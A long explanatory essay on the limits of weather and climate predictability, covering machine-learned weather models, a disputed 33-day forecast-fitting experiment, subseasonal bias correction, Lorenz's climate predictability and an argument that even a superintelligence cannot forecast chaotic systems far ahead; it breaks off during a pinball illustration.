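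For a longer forecast, the computer feeds the network's output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps of six hours or ten steps of 24 hours. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two states six hours apart and predicts the next one. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, has four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, because ERA5 and the starting states for most learned forecasts both come from fitting a physics-based model to observations.

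Learned models have beaten the leading physics-based models at lead times of up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). But learned models have not extended the range of forecasts by much. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network on one starting date a month in 2020 and 2021, and its anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after 9.3 days. A single run of ECMWF's current physics-based model typically falls to the same correlation on day eight or nine. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) notes that learned models deteriorate beyond two weeks and attributes this largely to training on fine details that are unpredictable at that range.

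### Why 40 years of data are enough

Meteorologists long doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past records alone. The obvious method is to search those records for a close match to today's weather, but Lorenz estimated in 1969 that such a match would take impractically long to occur. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that finding one would require about 10³⁰ years of records, far longer than the age of the universe.

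That estimate applies to a search for one past day that matches today's weather over a very large area. If the match has to agree with today on 30 independent features, each to within a tenth of its range, the search needs about 10³⁰ examples. But if tomorrow's weather in one district depends mainly on three features of the weather nearby, a thousand examples are enough to find a match for that district. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig suggest that learned models succeed by finding local matches of this kind and generalising from them.

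Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that a network fits one smooth rule to all its training examples rather than simply copying the nearest one, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another. They also argue that the training data make the problem easier by leaving out the small, fast motions in which errors grow fastest.

### Weather without precedent

A 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models outperform machine-learned ones on record-breaking extremes. A likely reason is that the laws of motion and heat still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, while a learned model has no examples of such events and has to extrapolate from milder ones.

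Learned models do better on extremes that resemble earlier ones. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) examined forecasts of 60 heat waves in the United States, made up to 20 days ahead. In most locations, GraphCast was more accurate than Pangu-Weather and an American physics-based ensemble. But GraphCast's forecasts were on average too cold before and during the heat waves in every season.

An event can also be new to one region but have happened in others. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 as evidence that learned models can draw on similar events elsewhere. This does not help with an event stronger than anything in the global record.

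### Fitting a starting state to the following month

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested how far ahead GraphCast could have forecast from a better starting state. They began with the ERA5 state for a past date and improved it.

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the current version of the starting state.
2. Compare every six-hourly step with ERA5's record of what happened, and combine the squared errors into a single number, L.
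3. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each starting value would change L.
4. Adjust the starting values to reduce L.
5. Repeat these steps up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved state.

The adjustment in step 4 is

x_new = x_old − η ∂L/∂x

where η controls its size. The search resembles 4D-Var, but ECMWF's version fits only twelve hours of data, while Vonich and Hakim fitted 14 or 32 days. Their L also has no penalty for moving away from the original state.

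Step 2 requires the weather record for the whole forecast period, so the procedure cannot produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way of finding these starting states in real time, and they describe their result as proof that such states exist.

They applied the 14-day version to 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data. At day ten, the mean squared error was on average 86 per cent lower than for forecasts from the original ERA5 states, which makes the typical error about 63 per cent smaller. The reduction in mean squared error ranged from 77 to 91 per cent across the starting times.

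For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33. The 27.5-day figure is a better guide to how long the fitted forecasts were useful, because a correlation of only about 0.32 was enough for significance. At that correlation, a forecast with realistic highs and lows has an RMSE about 17 per cent higher than climatology's.

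The 32-day fits needed extra numerical precision. In GraphCast, small differences between two starting states double about once a day. A standard 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in 2²⁴ (about 17 million), so a rounding error that doubles daily becomes as large as the number itself after 24 days. Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits, more than any instrument can achieve when measuring the atmosphere.

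Starting Pangu-Weather from each of the 732 fitted states reduced its mean squared error by 21 per cent at day four, when the improvement was largest, though some of its forecasts got worse. GraphCast's error fell by 62 per cent at day four. A 21 per cent reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error 11 per cent smaller, which adds about ten hours of lead time if errors double every two and a half days.

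Part of this difference is technical. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses, and has no input for vertical wind. Vonich and Hakim also had to interpolate the fitted states to a finer grid. Still, they conclude that the adjustments corrected errors in both GraphCast and ERA5.

### Tiny errors grow too slowly in learned models

A learned model can make good forecasts without correctly simulating how errors grow. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather lacks the very fast early growth of tiny errors that physics-based models produce. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

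In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models. They started each from five almost identical states for 26 June 2021, when North America had many thunderstorms. The states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on a grid fine enough to represent large thunderstorms.

In ICON, the variance of the high-altitude winds among the five runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the typical difference in wind grew about 300-fold. The growth was fastest where it was raining. After two days, the growth had slowed to about one doubling a day.

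Pangu-Weather and another learned model, Aurora, showed only the slow growth from the start. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast growth, but it came from rounding errors. These models normally run on graphics processors at reduced precision, which made the rounding errors larger than the differences under study. When Selz and Craig used ordinary processors instead, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and weakened in GraphCast. They could not run GenCast that way. The growth did not follow the pattern of rainfall in any of the six models.

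They then reduced the initial differences from the full analysis uncertainty to a thousandth of it, and measured how long the variance took to reach a quarter of its maximum. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days, even on coarser grids. In the learned models without noise, it kept increasing by the same amount with each tenfold reduction, as the ordinary horizon formula predicts.

This hardly matters for today's forecasts, because they start with errors a thousand times larger than the smallest ones in the test, and errors of that size grow at realistic rates in learned models too. But it matters to anyone using a learned model to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable for that purpose. Their detailed comparison covers only one starting date, and ICON is also a model, so its agreement with theory doesn't show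 directly how errors grow in the real atmosphere.

Newer models produce ensembles by adding random numbers inside the network. Chen and colleagues examined four of them, all started from the same date in June 2021: NeuralGCM's ensemble version, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS ENS. For weather features thousands of kilometres across, the spread among forecasts grew realistically. For features about 400 kilometres across, NeuralGCM's spread started at less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it shrank when it should have grown rapidly.

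Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models in general struggle to reproduce rapid small-scale growth, but this experiment clearly shows that difficulty only in NeuralGCM. The other three models started with so much spread at 400 kilometres that the spread had little room to grow. They had a different fault. They did not move energy from small motions to larger ones as the physics-based ensemble did, and in GenCast and AIFS ENS, energy built up at small scales.

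Selz and Craig trace the slow growth to errors in the training data. Suppose two days look the same in ERA5, but a difference too small for ERA5 to capture causes a storm on only one of them. A network trained to minimise its average error will predict something between the two outcomes for both days. It therefore learns to give nearly the same forecast for nearly identical states.

### Networks that predict the past

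Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause differently, by training networks to predict the weather backwards. They kept the design and data the same but swapped the input and output, so that each network learned to calculate yesterday's state from today's. On ERA5, the forward network's anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days, compared with 6.5 days for the backward network.

According to the physics, the backward network should have failed almost at once, because friction and mixing remove differences over time. Two pendulums released at 5 and 6 degrees both end up hanging nearly still, so a tiny error in measuring their final positions becomes a large error in calculating their earlier swings. In the atmosphere, friction removes the smallest eddies first, so errors in those eddies grow fastest when the equations run backwards.

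To find out why the backward networks worked, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz's 1996 system, where they could control what the training data contained. Their version attaches 32 small, fast variables to each of the eight large ones. They trained twelve networks, six running forwards and six backwards. Some received only the large variables and others all 264. The time step was one, five or ten times that of the program that generated the data. On the usual conversion to weather time, these are steps of 36 minutes, 3 hours and 6 hours.

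The table compares the two extremes.

| | Coarse data | Complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 8 large | 8 large and 256 small |
| Step | 6 hours | 36 minutes |
| Error in forecasts of the large variables | Small | About seven times larger |
| Growth of tiny errors in the large variables | About an eighth of the true rate | Close to the true rate |
| Backward prediction | Skilful | Fails rapidly |

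The networks trained on complete data behaved more like the real system but made worse forecasts of it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that every network makes errors, and that errors in the small variables grow quickly and spread to the large ones. A network trained only on the large variables learns the average effect of the small ones without predicting them, much as a parametrisation does in a physics-based model. But it can't represent the fast growth of errors in the variables it leaves out.

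They argue that ERA5 has the same effect on weather models. The dataset leaves out motions much smaller than its 31-kilometre grid, and a network with a 24-hour step skips everything that develops and disappears within a day. They attribute the accurate forecasts, the slow growth of tiny errors and the skilful backward predictions to coarse training data.

This account fits some evidence that errors in ERA5 cannot explain. Networks trained on output from a simplified climate model also showed slow error growth, even though that output contained no errors from combining a model with observations. Blurring from training to minimize average error is not a sufficient explanation either, since the Lorenz networks that showed rapid error growth were trained the same way.

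Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to one, tiny errors grew faster and their growth began to resemble that in ICON. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and after 2.0 days with the one-hour network.

The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiments. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour network to cover the same period, and every step adds an error. Selz and Craig note that Pangu-Weather's designers intended the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The one-hour network also produced unphysical results at high latitudes and more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. In the Lorenz system, the number of steps cannot fully explain the results, because networks trained only on the large variables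 generally kept their slow error growth even with the shortest step.

### Is the weather predictable for a month?

Vonich and Hakim interpret their 33-day result as a sign that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. The version of GraphCast they used has grid points about 110 kilometres apart, too far apart to represent thunderstorms. They argue that if errors from such small motions ruined every forecast within two weeks, GraphCast should not have been able to follow the real weather for a month from any starting state. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the slow error growth in learned models could be realistic.

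Some features of the fitted states support them. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an analysis. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. The procedure also worked on twelve cases from a different reanalysis. But applying the average adjustment alone reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

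The argument has a gap, because a starting state chosen with hindsight can cancel errors that nobody could have predicted. Take a system in which errors double at every step, and suppose that unseen small motions add an error m₁ at the first step, m₂ at the second, and so on. Someone who learns these values afterwards can shift the starting state by

δ = −(m₁/2 + m₂/4 + m₃/8 + …)

The shift doubles at each step and cancels the errors as they occur. The remaining error never exceeds the largest single m, however long the forecast runs. This works even if the errors are completely random, although a real forecast with such errors would soon fail. Each extra step requires a correction half as large as the last, which is consistent with the longer runs needing 64-bit numbers.

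In the fish-pond example, a starting density chosen afterwards kept the freshman's slightly wrong model accurate for ten weeks. Adjusting the starting state of a weather model can have the same effect, although the atmosphere is more complicated and the adjustment cannot cancel every error. A month-long fit therefore doesn't show that a month-long forecast is possible.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tested how much of the improvement came from compensating for errors in GraphCast. They kept the ERA5 starting state unchanged and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. To limit the number of adjustable values, they used *low-rank adaptation*. In its simplest form, this method changes a 1,000-by-500 table of weights by adding the product of a column of 1,000 numbers and a row of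 500, so 1,500 numbers control half a million changes.

| What the fit could change | Adjustable numbers | Reduction in error at day ten |
|---|---|---|
| One table of weights | 1,536 | 71% |
| All 64 tables, simplest form | 90,112 | 86% |
| All 64 tables, most flexible form | 2.9 million | 87% |
| The starting state | 10.8 million | About the same as for all 64 tables |

Adjusting the model worked about as well as adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both together also gave a similar improvement, whichever was allowed to change more. We therefore cannot tell from a better fit whether the original error was in the starting state or the model.

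The table also weakens one defence against the charge of *overfitting*, or matching one particular record without capturing anything more general. Vonich and Hakim had pointed out that the starting values they adjusted were only about 1.6 per cent as numerous as the values they were trying to match over 32 days. But neighbouring values in a weather record are closely related, and a fit with just 1,536 adjustable numbers removed most of the error at day ten.

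They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting state, accepting it only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's forecast, they changed GraphCast's weights instead. Without this check, the fitted starting states reduced the error in 500 hPa height over ten days by 79 per cent in GraphCast and 14 per cent in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 per cent. Also changing GraphCast's weights brought its reduction back up to 75 per cent.

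So more than half of GraphCast's original improvement did not depend on changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather. The remaining 31 per cent may not come from genuine corrections, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors. The referee's check of each change also used the later weather, so it relied on hindsight too. Vonich and Hakim now say that their results make the earlier interpretation of the 33-day figure less certain, and that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

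Their original experiment contains a further clue, because each forecast continued past the end of the period it was fitted to.

| Length of the fit | Advantage over the ordinary forecast disappears | Time since the end of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About day 30 | 16 days |
| 32 days | About day 37 | 5 days |

By the end of the fit, the 14-day forecasts already had errors about as large as those of an ordinary five-day forecast. After that, they lost accuracy at about the same rate as ordinary forecasts. A new forecast started from the ERA5 state on day 14 would have been more accurate. On weather that the fit had not used, the method showed no sign of breaking the two-week limit.

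Hindsight and compensation for model error therefore seem to explain most of the 33-day result. The atmosphere may still be predictable for somewhat longer than two weeks, but this experiment cannot establish that.

A simulated atmosphere would allow a clearer test. Researchers could treat a long run of a detailed physics-based model as the real weather, add realistic errors to its starting states, and then adjust those states to make GraphCast's forecasts match what followed. They would know the true starting states, so they could check whether the adjustments moved towards them or merely offset GraphCast's errors. They could also measure the simulation's forecast limit by running it from nearly identical starting states. If that limit were two weeks and the adjusted forecasts still matched the simulation for a month, long matches would not be evidence of a longer limit.

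For the real atmosphere, researchers could compare the adjusted starting states with observations from the same moment that ERA5 had not used. Genuine corrections should bring the states closer to those observations. To test for overfitting, researchers could join ten days of real weather to the next few calendar weeks from a different year, then adjust the starting state to match the whole sequence. A good match well beyond the join would suggest overfitting, because that sequence of weather never happened.

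## What can still be predicted after the detailed forecast has failed?

Physics-based and learned models both fail to predict the day-by-day sequence of weather beyond about two weeks, but some predictions remain accurate much further ahead. July in London will be warmer than January, whatever the weather is today, because London gets more sunlight in July. This forecast works because it concerns an average that depends on something predictable.

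### Two runs with the same statistics

A system's statistics can stay predictable after its trajectory has become unpredictable, as in the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). With r = 4, the two runs that started at 0.300000 and 0.300001 were near opposite ends of the range by step 20. After that, the position of one run doesn't help predict the position of the other.

Over thousands of steps, however, both runs spend the same share of their time in each part of the range. About 30 per cent of the values fall in the lowest fifth, 30 per cent in the highest fifth and only 13 per cent in the middle fifth. The exact long-run share of values below x is

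P(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x

This follows from the substitution x = sin²(πM/2), which turns the map into Lorenz's idealised rule for M. That rule stretches each half of the range over the whole of it, so values of M that start out evenly spread stay evenly spread. Mathematicians call a distribution that the rule leaves unchanged *invariant*. It is the map's climatology, and almost every starting value leads to it. (One exception is 0.75, which the map takes to itself.)

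The average of x over n steps typically differs from its long-run value of 0.5 by 0.354/√n. Two runs of 10,000 steps would therefore both average within about 0.004 of 0.5, even though their values at any one step are unrelated.

When r is reduced to 3.9, the largest value the map can produce is r/4, or 0.975. The value after that is 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.095, and a run between these two limits can never leave.

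| Range of x | Share of steps when r = 4 | Share of steps when r = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.095 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.095 to 0.975 | 70% | 100% |
| Above 0.975 | 10% | 0% |

A forecaster who knows that r will fall to 3.9 can predict that x will no longer reach its current lowest and highest values. Measuring the present value of x would not improve this prediction.

### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

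*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) defines climate as the statistics of all the states that occur during a long but finite period, and distinguishes two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the *first kind* is about how those statistics will change, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the *second kind* is about how the statistics depend on outside conditions, regardless of the order in which the states occur. Lorenz's example is the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The answer is a forecast for a particular century only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double.

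A weather forecast depends on the present state of the atmosphere. Climate projections for the end of this century depend mainly on an assumed future path for greenhouse gases, from which modellers calculate the weather statistics that would result.

The Earth's energy budget is enough for a simple estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The doubling reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. The Earth radiates roughly like a body at −18 °C, which emits about 3.8 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, so about one degree of warming would restore the balance if nothing else changed. Other changes, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, amplify the warming. This amplification is much harder to calculate, but neither calculation requires a forecast of the weather on any particular day.

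Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) describes the climate as chaotic but climate change as "simple and predictable". The direction of change in global average temperature fits that description better than the amount of warming or regional rainfall does.

Lorenz also noticed that the two kinds of prediction conflict, because a slow pattern that makes next year easier to predict also makes the effect of a change in conditions harder to measure. Suppose a change warms a region by 0.2 degrees, while the region's yearly averages naturally vary by 0.5 degrees. The difference between two simulated averages of N independent years has a typical error of 0.5√(2/N), so reducing the error to 0.1 degrees takes 50 simulated years under each set of conditions. But if a slow ocean pattern keeps the temperature much the same for ten years at a time, getting 50 independent values takes 500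 simulated years.

### Slow parts of the system

Lorenz explained that a forecast of next winter depends less on how fast small errors grow than on how slowly large errors approach their maximum. They approach it slowly in parts of the system that change slowly, and the main example is the ocean. The ocean changes slowly because water takes so much heat to warm. Warming just the top two and a half metres by one degree takes about as much heat as warming all the air above it by one degree.

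If warm and cold patterns of sea temperature tend to bring different weather, a forecaster can predict the average weather for the present pattern instead of the average for all years. This forecast will have some skill for as long as the sea temperature is predictable. Over a few months, assuming that the sea temperature will stay the same may be enough.

But day-to-day weather usually varies far more than these averages do. Suppose sea temperature typically shifts a region's average by 1 degree, daily weather adds a variation of 4 degrees, and the weather changes to something unrelated every five days. Averaging over n of these five-day spells divides the variance of the weather by n, so the correlation between a perfect forecast of the sea's effect and the actual average temperature is 1/√(1 + 16/n).

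| Forecast quantity | Independent spells of weather | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature on one day | 1 | 0.24 |
| Average over 30 days | 6 | 0.52 |
| Average over 90 days | 18 | 0.73 |

Long-range forecasters therefore predict averages. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. These figures were only illustrations, but they show why climate forecasts need not all have the same limit.

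El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, is the best-known slow source of forecast skill. A very strong one is now under way. The World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* gives a probability of nearly 100 per cent that it will persist through December to February, 90 per cent for February to April and 80 per cent for March to May. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a briefing from the US weather service, warm water began building up beneath the equatorial Pacific in mid-December 2025, about four months before the surface of the east-central Pacific began to warm steadily in mid-April.

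Forecasts of slow components also change. In October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave this El Niño an 83 per cent chance of being the strongest since 1950 for October to December. A month later, the Center had lowered the chance to about 60 per cent. It also cautioned that even a very strong El Niño only makes its usual weather effects more likely.

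### Forecasts for the third and fourth weeks

Forecasting is especially difficult between two and six weeks ahead, a range that meteorologists call the "predictability desert". By then the atmosphere's starting state provides little information, while the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Much of the remaining skill comes from occasional large-scale events. One is the *Madden–Julian Oscillation*, a region of heavy tropical rain that travels slowly eastwards. Another is a *sudden stratospheric warming*, in which the winds circling the Arctic in the stratosphere reverse direction. Northern Europe often turns cold and dry in the following weeks.

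In August 2025 ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts this far ahead. Each week, teams forecast the weekly values of temperature, sea-level pressure and precipitation around the world for days 19–25 and days 26–32. For each place, the organisers divide the weekly values for that time of year over the past 20 years into five equally common ranges, and the teams give the probability that the forecast week's value will fall in each.

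The score for one forecast is the *ranked probability score*,

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

where F_k is the forecast probability that the value will fall in range k or a lower one, and O_k is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Climatology gives each range 20 per cent. The *skill score* is 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' total RPS to climatology's. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than climatology.

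Suppose a forecaster gives the five ranges, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent in half of all weeks, and the reverse in the other half. If these probabilities are calibrated, the forecaster's average RPS is 0.735, compared with 0.80 for climatology. The skill score is 1 − 0.735/0.80, or about 0.08. The best forecasts at this lead time have skill scores near this value.

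### Correcting the probabilities

*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes *probabilistic bias correction*, a four-step method for improving subseasonal forecasts without building a new weather model. *Nature* published the method in October 2026.

1. Count the fraction of ensemble members that fall in each of the five ranges.
2. Adjust these probabilities for the place, the time of year and the range, using errors in the model's past forecasts.
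3. Separately, blend the original probabilities with recent observations and climatology.
4. Average the two results.

If a model has usually given the warmest range a 30 per cent chance in a place where temperatures fall in that range 20 per cent of the time, step 2 will tend to lower that probability. Guan and colleagues retrained the method every day, using only data that would have been available when the forecast was issued.

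They tested it on forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2016 to 2024. The table compares the results with the same forecasts after ECMWF's usual bias correction.

| Weekly quantity | Skill score with ECMWF's usual correction | Effect of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% higher |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% higher |
| Precipitation | Near zero | Consistently positive |

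These gains are widespread but small in absolute terms. Even a 37 per cent increase raises a score of 0.07 only to 0.10. The method also helped with extremes. For the warmest 5 per cent of weeks, it raised a skill score of 0.07 by 51 per cent in the third week.

The table does not support the claim in Winn (2026), *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, an MIT announcement, that the method doubled the accuracy of a "gold-standard" model. In the paper, the doubling is relative to ECMWF's learned model, whose average score in 2025 was only 0.03. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, the web page of the team that entered the method in the competition, makes a similar claim about the physics-based model, but for an entry called MicroDuet, which combined bias correction with a neural network that adjusts ECMWF's ensemble members. Doubling a skill score also does not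 double accuracy, since raising the score from 0.08 to 0.16 reduces the RPS by only about 9 per cent.

From September to November 2025, MicroDuet came first in the competition for all three quantities at both lead times, ahead of physics-based models from six forecasting centres and entries from 34 teams. It led again in the winter. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, found that over those two seasons MicroDuet was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based model for every quantity. The best purely learned model showed a clear advantage only for precipitation. But ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists other teams as the top scorers for spring 2026.

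Fahad and Singh (2026), in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, suggest that forecasting at this range is difficult for purely learned models because a few decades of records contain many storms but few independent examples of El Niño or the Madden–Julian Oscillation. Physics-based models can simulate these slow patterns without learning them from examples, and machine learning can then correct some of their errors. Forecast skill also depends on the state of these patterns. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) notes that the competition's forecasts were particularly skilful during the current El Niño.

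### Why this does not break the two-week limit

The two-week limit concerns the detailed sequence of weather, so the bias-correction result does not challenge 50 years of chaos theory, contrary to Paul's (2026) article in *Popular Science*, *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*. A forecaster can correctly give an unusually warm week a 30 per cent chance instead of 20 per cent without being able to predict the weather on any particular day of that week. The method removes recurring errors and makes better use of whatever signal remains, but it cannot recover information about the starting state that chaos has already destroyed.

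In a 1975 paper, Lorenz put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks, then asked whether forecasters could still predict the character of a whole winter or century.

Judah Cohen, an MIT climatologist and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Winn that he had never completely believed in the two-week limit. He thinks it "may have held people back from exploring forecasting beyond the two-week range". In his view, the atmosphere keeps returning to a few patterns, and forecasters can use the present pattern to predict which one will come next.

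The limit on daily forecasts does not rule out all forecasts, so Cohen has a point if researchers took it that way. But his argument gives no reason to expect accurate daily forecasts a month ahead. Sudden stratospheric warmings are also an unreliable guide to surface weather. In simulations with ECMWF's new machine-learning model, only 49 per cent of them had a strong effect at the surface, and ECMWF's physics-based model gave almost the same figure.

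### ECMWF's learned model for six-week forecasts

Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, announced on 4 December that ECMWF had begun running that learned model, AIFS-SUBS, experimentally in real time, with forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model is adapted from the learned ensemble that ECMWF uses for shorter forecasts. Each step covers 24 hours instead of six, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168, and errors have fewer chances to accumulate. ECMWF also added more levels in the stratosphere to capture sudden warmings. It added the heat radiated to space as well, which helps to track the tropical rain clouds of the Madden–Julian Oscillation.

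In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested the model on data from 2007 to 2011, which they had left out of its training. Its probability forecasts for weeks two to six were about as skilful overall as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It predicted the oscillation's rain clouds better, with a correlation above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. Five years contain few independent examples of the oscillation, so Schloer and colleagues caution that more testing is needed to confirm this gain.

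In one forecast from 13 January 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted the sudden stratospheric warming later that month, while none of the physics-based members did. AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based model, although its grid is much coarser. This saving could make ensembles of around a thousand members practical.

AIFS-SUBS simulates only the atmosphere, even though much of the predictability at this range comes from the ocean, land and sea ice. In the competition, a version of AIFS-SUBS was significantly less skilful than the physics-based model over the tropical Pacific, where the ocean has a particularly strong influence. Schloer and colleagues plan to add ocean and land components.

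One of its first public forecasts, started on 29 November, puts temperatures in Christmas week about one degree above normal across most of Europe. Snell describes such a forecast as a shift in the odds relative to climatology, and it does not show which day will be mildest.

### When the statistics become unpredictable too

Long-run statistics are a safe basis for prediction only if the system has just one set of them. Lorenz called such a system *transitive*, and a system with two or more possible sets *intransitive*. A third type, which he called *almost intransitive*, keeps one set of statistics for a long time and then switches to another. He noted a conjecture that the Earth's climate is of this type, with one set of statistics for ice ages and another for the warm periods between them. If so, a record from a warm period would be a poor guide to the statistics of an ice age.

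A single equation shows how a system with two attractors can change abruptly:

dx/dt = x − x³ + F

Here x is like a temperature measured from a midpoint, and F is like outside heating. When F is zero, x settles at −1 if it starts below zero and at 1 if it starts above, so even a forecast for the distant future depends on the starting state. The table shows where x settles if it starts at −1 and F rises slowly.

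| Outside heating F | Value at which x settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 |

The lower attractor disappears when F passes 0.385, and x jumps to the upper one. A smooth curve through the first four values would miss this jump and put x at about −0.66 when F reaches 0.4. If F is then reduced to zero, x stays on the upper attractor and settles at 1.

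Abrupt changes can also happen in a system with only one attractor. If r in the logistic map falls from 3.9 to 3.83, the chaos ends, and almost every run settles into a cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. The broad distribution of values becomes three spikes. Someone who had seen only how the distribution changes between r = 4 and r = 3.9 would have no reason to expect this.

Statistical predictions can also fail when outside conditions go beyond those on record. Lorenz warned that a formula fitted to observations may become inaccurate outside their range. His example was a formula for how much sunlight the Earth reflects at a given temperature, which might not hold in an ice age because all the standard weather observations behind it come from a warm period. Physics-based climate models contain such formulas, and the hawkmoth dispute is partly about how far to trust these models in conditions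 where nobody can check their results.

The same problem affects corrections learned from past forecasts. If this winter's El Niño turns out to be the strongest since 1950, the recent record will contain no equally strong event from which to learn its effects. Combining physics with machine learning does not always help with extreme events either. Fahad and Singh's system, which uses a neural network to refine a physics-based ensemble, improved the average scores for temperature and precipitation, but both the original and refined ensembles missed the 2022 floods in Pakistan.

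## How much further could a far more intelligent forecaster see?

A far more intelligent forecaster could probably extend detailed weather forecasts by several days, but not by months. Noise that nobody can remove limits how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system that amplifies it. The limit matters less to someone who can act on the system, because they can often control it well with only short forecasts.

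### The argument for a ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. The paper defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or unlimited memory and computing power, that still has to obey the laws of physics. A superintelligence might do no better than people at tic-tac-toe, because people already play it almost perfectly. The paper focuses on tasks that are too hard for any intelligence, and argues that these include some forecasts.

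1. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, outside influences disturb the system, and theories may fail where nobody has tested them. A better forecaster could reduce these errors, but not the thermal and quantum noise at very small scales.
3. In some systems, chaos amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty to a visible size surprisingly quickly.
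4. From then on, no intelligence can predict the detailed motion.
5. Planning relies on prediction, so intelligence becomes much less useful for dealing with such a system.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. Steps 1 to 4 are sound for any system in which chaos connects the atomic scale to the visible one. Step 5, which moves from forecasting to acting, has drawn most of the criticism.

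### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) illustrates the argument with an idealised game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces without losing speed. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line on which it arrived. If the incoming path shifts sideways by a small distance δ, then θ changes by δ/(R cos θ), and the outgoing direction changes by twice as much. After the ball has crossed a gap of length L, the shifted and unshifted paths are a distance δ′ apart:

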